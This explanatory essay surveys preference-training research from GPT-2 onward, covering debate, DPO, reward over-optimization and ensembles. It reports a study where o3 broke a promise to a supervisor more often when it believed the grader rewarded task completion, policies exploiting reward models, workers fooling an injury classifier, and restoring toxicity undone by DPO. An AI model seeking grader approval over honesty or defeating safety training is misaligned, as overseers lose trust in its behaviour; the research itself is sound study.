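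These disappointing results are much more informative because humans wrote the arguments. If GPT-2 had written them, it would have been impossible to tell whether the problem was debate itself or the model's weak arguments. Parrish and colleagues checked a sample of the human arguments and rated them above 7 out of 10 on average, so poor writing is an unlikely explanation. The time limits, the use of fiction or the multiple-choice format might still explain the results.

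Researchers later trained language models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. If that holds more widely, a test with weak debaters would underestimate how well debate can work. GPT-2's debating ability wasn't measured in this work, but its tendency to invent facts and abandon lines of reasoning suggests it would have debated poorly.

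### Seeking the grader's approval

The small Sudoku generator learned to exploit its classifier by trial and error. A more capable model could instead infer that a grader exists, predict what it rewards, and act on that prediction.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want, so a model pursuing either will behave the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) set the two in conflict by changing the model's beliefs.

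The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in an invented world where the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second set reversed those preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and put both copies in the same situation. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but did not show models obeying either one, so imitation could not explain the result.

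In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Let p₁ be how often it broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and p₂ how often it did so when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers' measure of the difference, which they used mainly for tests of coding style, is the gap in log odds:

gap = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₂ / (1 − p₂) )

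| Version of o3, without safety training | p₁ | p₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, though not on every task, when the conflict was over something harmless, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code.

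This method works only if the new belief changes what the model does, not just what it says when asked. Even with modern models, the researchers' early attempts often got the right answers to direct questions but didn't change the model's behavior on other tasks, so they had to revise the training recipe.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested that ability in older base models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The test prompt named Pangolin and asked a question in English, without mentioning German. To succeed, the model had to recall the description and answer in German.

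When the training data repeated one description of each chatbot, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 acted on the description at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. With 300 different wordings, it reached 17%. Even the smallest GPT-3 models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they improved less at acting on them. A researcher could therefore train a small model to state what its grader rewards, but would have no way to test whether the model would act on that knowledge.

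Berglund and colleagues then built a variant of the film-review task. They used PPO with a KL penalty to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this reward for a review y:

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · German(y)

The sentiment score ran from 0 to 1, and German(y) was 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and mentioned Pangolin. After 500 updates, models that had trained on Pangolin's description wrote in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. Models that had trained on the other chatbots' descriptions never learned to earn the bonus, and their reward leveled off at 0.94.

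A fact the model learned from documents led PPO to a reward that it did not find by trial and error. But the fact was about a chatbot's language, and the model had no information about the grader. The experiment shows one part of reward-seeking, in a model that became available just as the GPT-2 period was ending.

### Choosing a failure that anyone can recognize

A weak model could still be useful if researchers chose a suitable question. In 2022 Daniel Ziegler, who had led OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment, and a team at Redwood Research wanted to know how close a system could come to never making a particular mistake. They needed a mistake that people could confidently identify to study this.

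For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on fan fiction. The model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A separate classifier estimated whether the new sentence introduced a physical injury, and the program rejected any sentence that scored above a very low threshold. The team chose this task partly because non-experts could spot failures and relatively small models could perform acceptably.

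The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled examples. Hired workers then tried to fool it by writing descriptions of injuries that it would accept as safe. The researchers added these attacks to the training data, along with GPT-3 rewordings of them. In the last round, workers used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

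| Measure | Before training on attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fool the classifier by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary samples | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Raters' preference for filtered text over unfiltered | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Training the classifier on attacks roughly doubled the effort needed to find a new one. It made no measurable difference on ordinary samples, but the original classifier already missed so few injuries there that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The strict threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet raters found the accepted sentences almost as good as unfiltered text.

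GPT-Neo's limitations mattered little here. Raters had to answer one question about one sentence, which they could do even if the plot was absurd, whereas Branwen had to judge whether each poem made sense. People also wrote or guided most of the attacks, so the difficulty of the test didn't depend on GPT-Neo's writing ability. The experiment used no RLHF, since the story-writing model was never trained on the classifier's scores. Its results concern the reliability of a filter, and a more capable model might produce subtler injuries than GPT-Neo did.

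### Size, pretraining or instruction data

GPT-2 was small, trained on much less text than later models, and not trained to follow instructions. Any of these could explain why it was unsuitable for the harder safety questions.

The case for instruction data was strong by 2022. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reported that T0, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many existing language tasks rewritten as prompts, often beat models many times its size on new tasks. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

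But instruction data did not help every small model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Jason Wei (not Jerry Wei, who led the flattery study), Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained five sizes of a Google model on about 40 tasks written as instructions, then tested them on kinds of task left out of training. The models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved, while those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion got worse. The researchers suggest that learning the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

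If that were a general rule, instruction training would have been useless for GPT-2 and GPT-J. It probably isn't, since T0 and OpenAI's small model benefited even though they were smaller than the size at which the method began to help in that experiment. They used different data, and T0 also had a different architecture.

Google released Flan-T5 in 2022 in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,836 tasks, according to *Transformer models* (2023). Size still mattered despite this much larger collection of instructions. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (2023) found that scores rose with size from the 80-million to the 780-million-parameter version, but described the results of all three versions under a billion as "not very good". The largest of those three was almost exactly the size of GPT-2 large.

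Pretraining also matters. *CLASS-IT* (2025) tested instruction training on very small models pretrained on only about as much text as a person might encounter. It helped somewhat when the models received further training on a specific task, but the benefit was less clear without it. The billion-parameter Llama that Seo and colleagues could test for flattery is at the other extreme. It had more pretraining and more instruction training than GPT-2, so comparing the two models can't show how much each kind of training contributed to the improvement.

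In March 2023, the data software company Databricks ran a cleaner test. It fine-tuned GPT-J, one of the old models, on instruction data and changed nothing else.

### Following an instruction and answering it well

In *Hello Dolly*, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J for 30 minutes on one machine, using about 50,000 instructions with answers from Stanford's Alpaca project. They called the resulting model Dolly.

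When asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, the original GPT-J wrote a conversation in which one participant advises against writing love letters to the dead, while Dolly wrote a letter. When asked to advertise a secondhand camera, GPT-J imitated a worried forum post about a possible scam, and Dolly wrote an advertisement. In a comment also titled *Hello Dolly*, Willison described the raw model as "extremely difficult to interact with".

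GPT-J's size and pretraining had not changed, so the missing instruction data must explain much of its failure to respond to requests. Databricks concluded more broadly that much of the progress in models like ChatGPT might come from such data, and less from larger or better base models. Its examples support a narrower conclusion, since Conover and colleagues note that the striking improvement was in following instructions, not in the quality of the text.

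Dolly's answers were often poor. Its list of five science fiction books included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice and *The Lord of the Rings*, which is fantasy. Its love letter to Poe included the line "I never wanted to see you again." Its advertisement for the Nikon D750 listed a nine-point autofocus system, but the camera has 51 points. A rater can easily see the repeated book, but only someone who knows or checks the camera's specifications will catch the autofocus mistake.

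Instruction training therefore made some new comparisons possible. A rater could pick the more accurate of two book lists from Dolly, which would have been pointless with GPT-J's remarks about procrastination. But a wrong number in an advertisement doesn't show that the model would knowingly deceive a buyer. A researcher would also need evidence that it could have given the right number.

In early 2023 Yanjia Li, a student at Stanford, took the same approach with a much smaller model, applying the full RLHF procedure to the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 medium. According to Weights & Biases' *Stanford Student Builds Mini ChatGPT*, Li first trained the model to imitate replies from half of Anthropic's conversation data, then trained a reward model on the other half and used PPO to train the model against it.

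ChatGPT judged the results and preferred the final model to the original GPT-2 in 96% of cases and to the version trained only by imitation in 88%. The project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *minChatGPT*, states emphatically that human feedback also helps small models.

The 96% was easy to reach, because the original GPT-2's answers were often short and incoherent. The 88% is more interesting, since both models had learned to write something like a conversation. However, ChatGPT may have favored fluent answers, and neither figure measures how often the answers were correct. Li warned that the model did not perform comparably to systems built on large models and that nobody had tested its safety. GPT-2 medium could evidently learn what a reply looks like, but a study of honesty would need a model that could do much more.

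The results on written criticism show the same limit. Instruction training raised the success rate of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.1% to 2.5% but lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's rate. Even with this training, the models couldn't reliably make the requested edits. More examples of that task might have helped, but a method that learns from people's comments has to work for requests nobody anticipated.

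Researchers who study misbehavior in small models now often check that the output makes sense before deciding whether it is harmful. For example, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Another model scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

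The second condition keeps incoherent answers from counting as misaligned, but a weak model is still hard to assess. Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 answers are incoherent and that 5 of the other 10 are misaligned. If the incoherent answers stay in the total, the misalignment rate is only 5%, even though half of the coherent answers are misaligned.

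## 2023 to 2026: later tests of the early findings

Better open models became available in 2023, so researchers could check which early results had depended on GPT-2. Some also kept using GPT-2, usually for questions that didn't require it to follow instructions or get facts right. A method published in May 2023 added to the early evidence that PPO was hard to run and could fail to find the best policy for its own objective.

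### Training on comparisons without PPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works backward from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Any policy is the best one for some reward, and that reward is β log(π/ρ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model compares two texts with the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the policy:

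loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_c|x) / ρ(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / ρ(y_r|x) ) )

As before, y_c is the text the rater chose and y_r is the text the rater rejected. When training starts, the policy π equals the reference model ρ, and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen text ten times as likely and the rejected text a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model in memory, and training doesn't require generating text from the policy. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order, and without that weighting the policy's text can degenerate.

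In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford first tested DPO on film reviews with GPT-2 large. They used a sentiment classifier to label the preferred review in each pair, so they knew the true reward. They trained 22 policies with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, and measured each policy's reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It outperformed even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores, although DPO used only the preference labels.

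DPO and PPO aim for the same optimum, so PPO must have fallen short of it. This supports what Khalifa and colleagues saw in 2020, when their PPO policy kept writing the same two texts. But DPO can't correct a bad target, so it will train a model to copy if raters reward copying.

The second test started from CarperAI's supervised summarizer, a GPT-J model. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

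The first gap is small compared with the effect of changing GPT-4's instructions. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time when asked which covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as often as they agreed with one another, but the choice of prompt changed which method won. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because its result was closer to that of human judges, who preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

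### Repeating OpenAI's experiments

Later in 2023, Shengyi Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code in PyTorch, the software most researchers now use. Their learning curves on the two style tasks were nearly identical to those from the original code, although they had to substitute similar text for some of OpenAI's data, which had been lost or corrupted. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

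Matching the curves required a change to Adam, the optimizer. Adam divides each update by an estimate of the gradient's usual size plus a small constant ε, which prevents division by numbers close to zero. OpenAI's software, TensorFlow, uses ε as given. In PyTorch, the equivalent constant at step t is

ε · √(1 − b₂^t)

where b₂ is usually 0.999. At the first step this is only about 3% of ε, so early updates can be much larger. After two epochs of training, the token whose probability had risen most was 1.81 times as likely as before with PyTorch's Adam, compared with 1.23 times with OpenAI's. The KL divergence was about six times as large.

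The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version of Adam. With GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused sudden jumps in reward and KL divergence. In one run, KL divergence reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6. A team that tested its code only on the smallest model would probably have missed the problem.

Huang and colleagues could not reproduce the summarization results. A run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, at $31 an hour for the machine. The reward rose, but the summaries did not show the selective copying that OpenAI had reported. The team called the training brittle and thought the policy had overfitted, so the failed reproduction is weak evidence against OpenAI's result.

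In 2024 Huang led a larger project at Hugging Face, with academic collaborators, that repeated OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiment. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, each with four random seeds. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with human raters and with GPT-3.5, which also judged the finished summaries.

| Reward model's parameters | Agreement with raters | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
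|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 63% | About 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 67% | 73% |
| 6.9 billion | 69% | 77% |

The largest reward model came close to the 70% accuracy that OpenAI had reported for one of similar size. GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Open models therefore reproduced the findings that preference training improves summaries and that larger models benefit more.

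The smallest models still exploited the reward model. In two of the 1-billion-parameter runs, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time. One summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme" and continued without spaces. These runs had earned a higher reward than the others even after the KL penalty, so PPO had optimized its objective as intended. With β at 0.05, a divergence of 85 nats reduced the reward by only about 4 points, and the reward model's higher scores for the bad text more than offset that. A group that could do only one run might have gotten either a useful summarizer or one of these failures.

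Several small choices in the code also changed the results:

- Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding. Training then ignores that token, so the model may never learn to stop writing. A separate padding token fixes this.
- The reward model learned to score a summary only at its end-of-text token, and its scores elsewhere were nearly always negative. The researchers gave any summary without that token a fixed reward of −1. This resembles the rule about periods that ruined Branwen's music runs, but the summarizer could learn to satisfy it.
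- Dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well.

PPO's summaries were longer than the supervised model's, and GPT-3.5, which judged them, favored longer PPO summaries. But PPO also won when the researchers compared summaries of similar length, so length doesn't explain the whole improvement.

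The team also tested DPO, which trains a policy that defines a reward and can therefore serve as a reward model. At all three sizes, the DPO policy predicted raters' choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons.

### Measuring when optimization becomes harmful

The early evidence of reward exploitation was mostly anecdotal. A policy produced gibberish or stories that kept turning to weddings, but nobody knew how far a policy could be optimized against a reward model before its outputs got worse. Measuring this with human raters would require an enormous number of ratings, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead.

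This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the policy's gold score. Ziegler and colleagues had used the Amazon classifier in much the same way in 2019, but with a far simpler reward.

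The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimization. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. For PPO, the gold score followed

R = d · (a − b · log d)

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The formula for that method is

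R = d · (a − b · d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method, and b is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, the PPO formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20 nats. By 148 nats, the score has fallen back to zero, the same as the original policy's.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for samples of up to 60,000. The PPO formula is less reliable. It can't be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

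Larger reward models had a lower b, so the policy could improve for longer before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) was still addressing that problem.

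Pang and colleagues had cited simulations in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more. But Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. If this holds more widely, small policies like those in the early experiments are reasonable models for studying over-optimization, though two sizes are too few to be confident.

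The other result supports the argument that a KL penalty has little effect beyond that of stopping the run early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. OpenAI's 2019 result therefore still holds, but in a weaker form, because the penalty is only one way to keep a policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be especially sensitive to their training settings.

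DPO has no separate reward model, but it also over-optimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length.

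### Five reward models instead of one

Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement among copies of a reward model predicted its errors poorly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether using several reward models could still protect a policy from overoptimization.

In "Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" (2023), Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with public models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with some instruction training, and the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A public 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold scores. In some runs, they reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

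Each group contained five reward models trained on the same data from the same pretrained model. Only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data differed. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a charge for disagreement,

R = mean − λ · variance

Suppose four reward models give a strange text 3 points and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give an ordinary text 1 point. The strange text has the higher average, 2 against 1. But its lowest score is −2, and the third rule gives it 0 when λ is 0.5. The ordinary text scores 1 under both of those rules, so the policy gets a higher reward for producing it.

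With best-of-n sampling, these two cautious rules prevented over-optimization at every level the researchers tested. Using a group of reward models instead of one raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging alone still allowed over-optimization when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A policy trained against a single reward model needed a larger penalty (β = 0.2), which lowered its final score considerably.

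This result is more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's, probably because the copies' scores differ more on the strange text that optimization produces than on ordinary summaries. But the reversed labels were random, so the test did not cover shortcuts that many raters share.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining separately pretrained reward models made their errors harder for a policy to exploit than combining reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, as Gleave and Irving had suspected. But the separately pretrained models still shared some errors, and policies exploited those.

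*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an option for groups with little memory, a single 1.3-billion-parameter network with three output layers. It protected the policy from reward overoptimisation about as well as three complete reward models.

### What DPO changes inside GPT-2

Training made GPT-2 less toxic in the early experiments, but it was unclear whether the model had lost the ability to write toxic text or had only stopped using it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) investigated this question in GPT-2 medium, which was practical because the model is small enough to examine closely and insults are easy to recognize.

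Each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers contains a block with 4,096 pairs of vectors, called keys and values. If x is the network's internal state at that point, the block adds

Σ f(x · k_i) · v_i

to it. The key k_i determines how strongly the state activates the pair, and the value v_i makes some words more likely and others less. The function f is close to zero for most negative inputs, so most pairs contribute little at any one time.

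To find the pairs responsible for toxic text, the researchers trained a simple classifier on GPT-2's internal states as it processed online comments, then looked for values that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's toxicity vector. Several of these values mainly promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of these values from the last layer's state reduced toxicity, which suggests that the model used it to produce toxic text.

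They automatically generated 24,576 pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations for DPO, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs. They then tested the model on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text and scored its continuations with Perspective. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
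| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven keys made ten times as large | 0.458 | 23.3 |

DPO hardly changed the toxic values. It made tiny changes throughout the network, which together moved the internal state away from the keys that activated those values. Enlarging seven of the roughly 98,000 keys brought the toxicity back.

This supports Korbak and colleagues' conclusion from pretraining that avoiding learning bad behavior is better than unlearning it later. It also helps explain why other researchers could undo the safety training of larger models with as few as 100 examples. But the experiment used only GPT-2 medium, and toxicity depends on individual words more than dishonesty does. The attack also requires access to the weights, so it doesn't directly show how a prompt could get past the training. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL term in DPO keeps the changes small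 and spread out, but did not test this.

### GPT-2-sized models after LLaMA

Other researchers revisited whether preference training helps small models at all. In *BabyStories*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained two sizes of GPT-2 from scratch for BabyLM, a competition to train language models on limited text. They used about 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13.

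Two students picked the best and worst of four stories for each of 100 prompts, which gave 500 comparisons for the reward model. The researchers then used trlX's PPO with its default settings. Another student rated each model's stories for 100 new prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency with the opening | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 7.84 | 6.11 | 3.49 | 1.94 |
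| The same after PPO | 6.82 | 5.66 | 3.37 | 1.89 |
| 774 million parameters | 7.65 | 6.23 | 3.94 | 2.35 |
| The same after PPO | 7.62 | 6.21 | 4.48 | 2.87 |

PPO made the smaller model's stories worse, but it made the larger model's stories more consistent and may have improved their plots. After the opening "Yesterday I went to the aquarium", the smaller model kept repeating "we are going to be able to help each other". The difference between the two models fits CarperAI's finding that PPO without supervised training helped only larger models, but the evidence is weak. One rater judged the stories, and 500 comparisons is far fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to become useful. Even the best plot score was under 3 out of 10, so the rater was mostly choosing among stories that made little sense.

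*Once Upon a Time* (2025), a later BabyLM project, replaced the human raters with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It used TRL's PPO with a starting β of 0.2, as in the film-review notebook. Scores on five of six language benchmarks changed by less than a point, and the sixth rose from 30.3 to 33.1. Zhao and colleagues had also found almost no change in grammar benchmarks. Training on stories seems to have done little for a small model's general English ability.

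In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (March 2026), Feng and Yang tested DPO on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The first task was to decide whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. The model got 89.87% right with supervised training alone and 90.05% with DPO added. The difference is about 73 of 40,430 pairs, and they ran each version only once, so it could easily be chance.

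The task also gave DPO little opportunity to help. There were only two possible answers, and the "preferred" one was simply the correct label, so each comparison contained the same information as a supervised example. (The loss printed in the paper also leaves out the reference model, which standard DPO includes.)

Their second task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. DPO improved overlap with the real poems by at most 0.28 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as the score varied when the same model wrote the poems again. This is a weak test of DPO because it used at most 325 comparisons, but it shows that GPT-2 still had trouble with poetry. Before DPO, the best supervised model wrote "Who liped in assent to kiss each other's burs", which is the kind of line Branwen had already seen.

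Arithmetic is a much better subject for such a small model because a program can check the answer. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) asked in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* whether a KL penalty prevents a policy from learning something new. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits and write out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

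Most steps were the same as before, but at a few tokens the model had to handle the extra digit. It tended to treat the number as shorter than it was, and a mistake there always led to a wrong answer. The ordinary KL penalty kept pulling the policy back toward these mistakes. The researchers therefore weakened the penalty wherever the reference model was uncertain, multiplying the charge for each token by

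( (H_max − H) / H_max )^k

H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and k controls the strength of the effect. If the reference model is certain, the full penalty applies. If it instead gives two characters from a vocabulary of 20 a 50% chance each, and k is 10, the penalty for that token falls to about 7% of the full penalty.

The policy with the adjusted penalty learned eight-digit addition much better. This supports Ramamurthy and colleagues' explanation that PPO failed on CommonGen because the penalty holds a policy back when the reference model can't do the task. The adjustment wouldn't help if the reference model were confidently wrong, because the penalty would then stay at nearly full strength.
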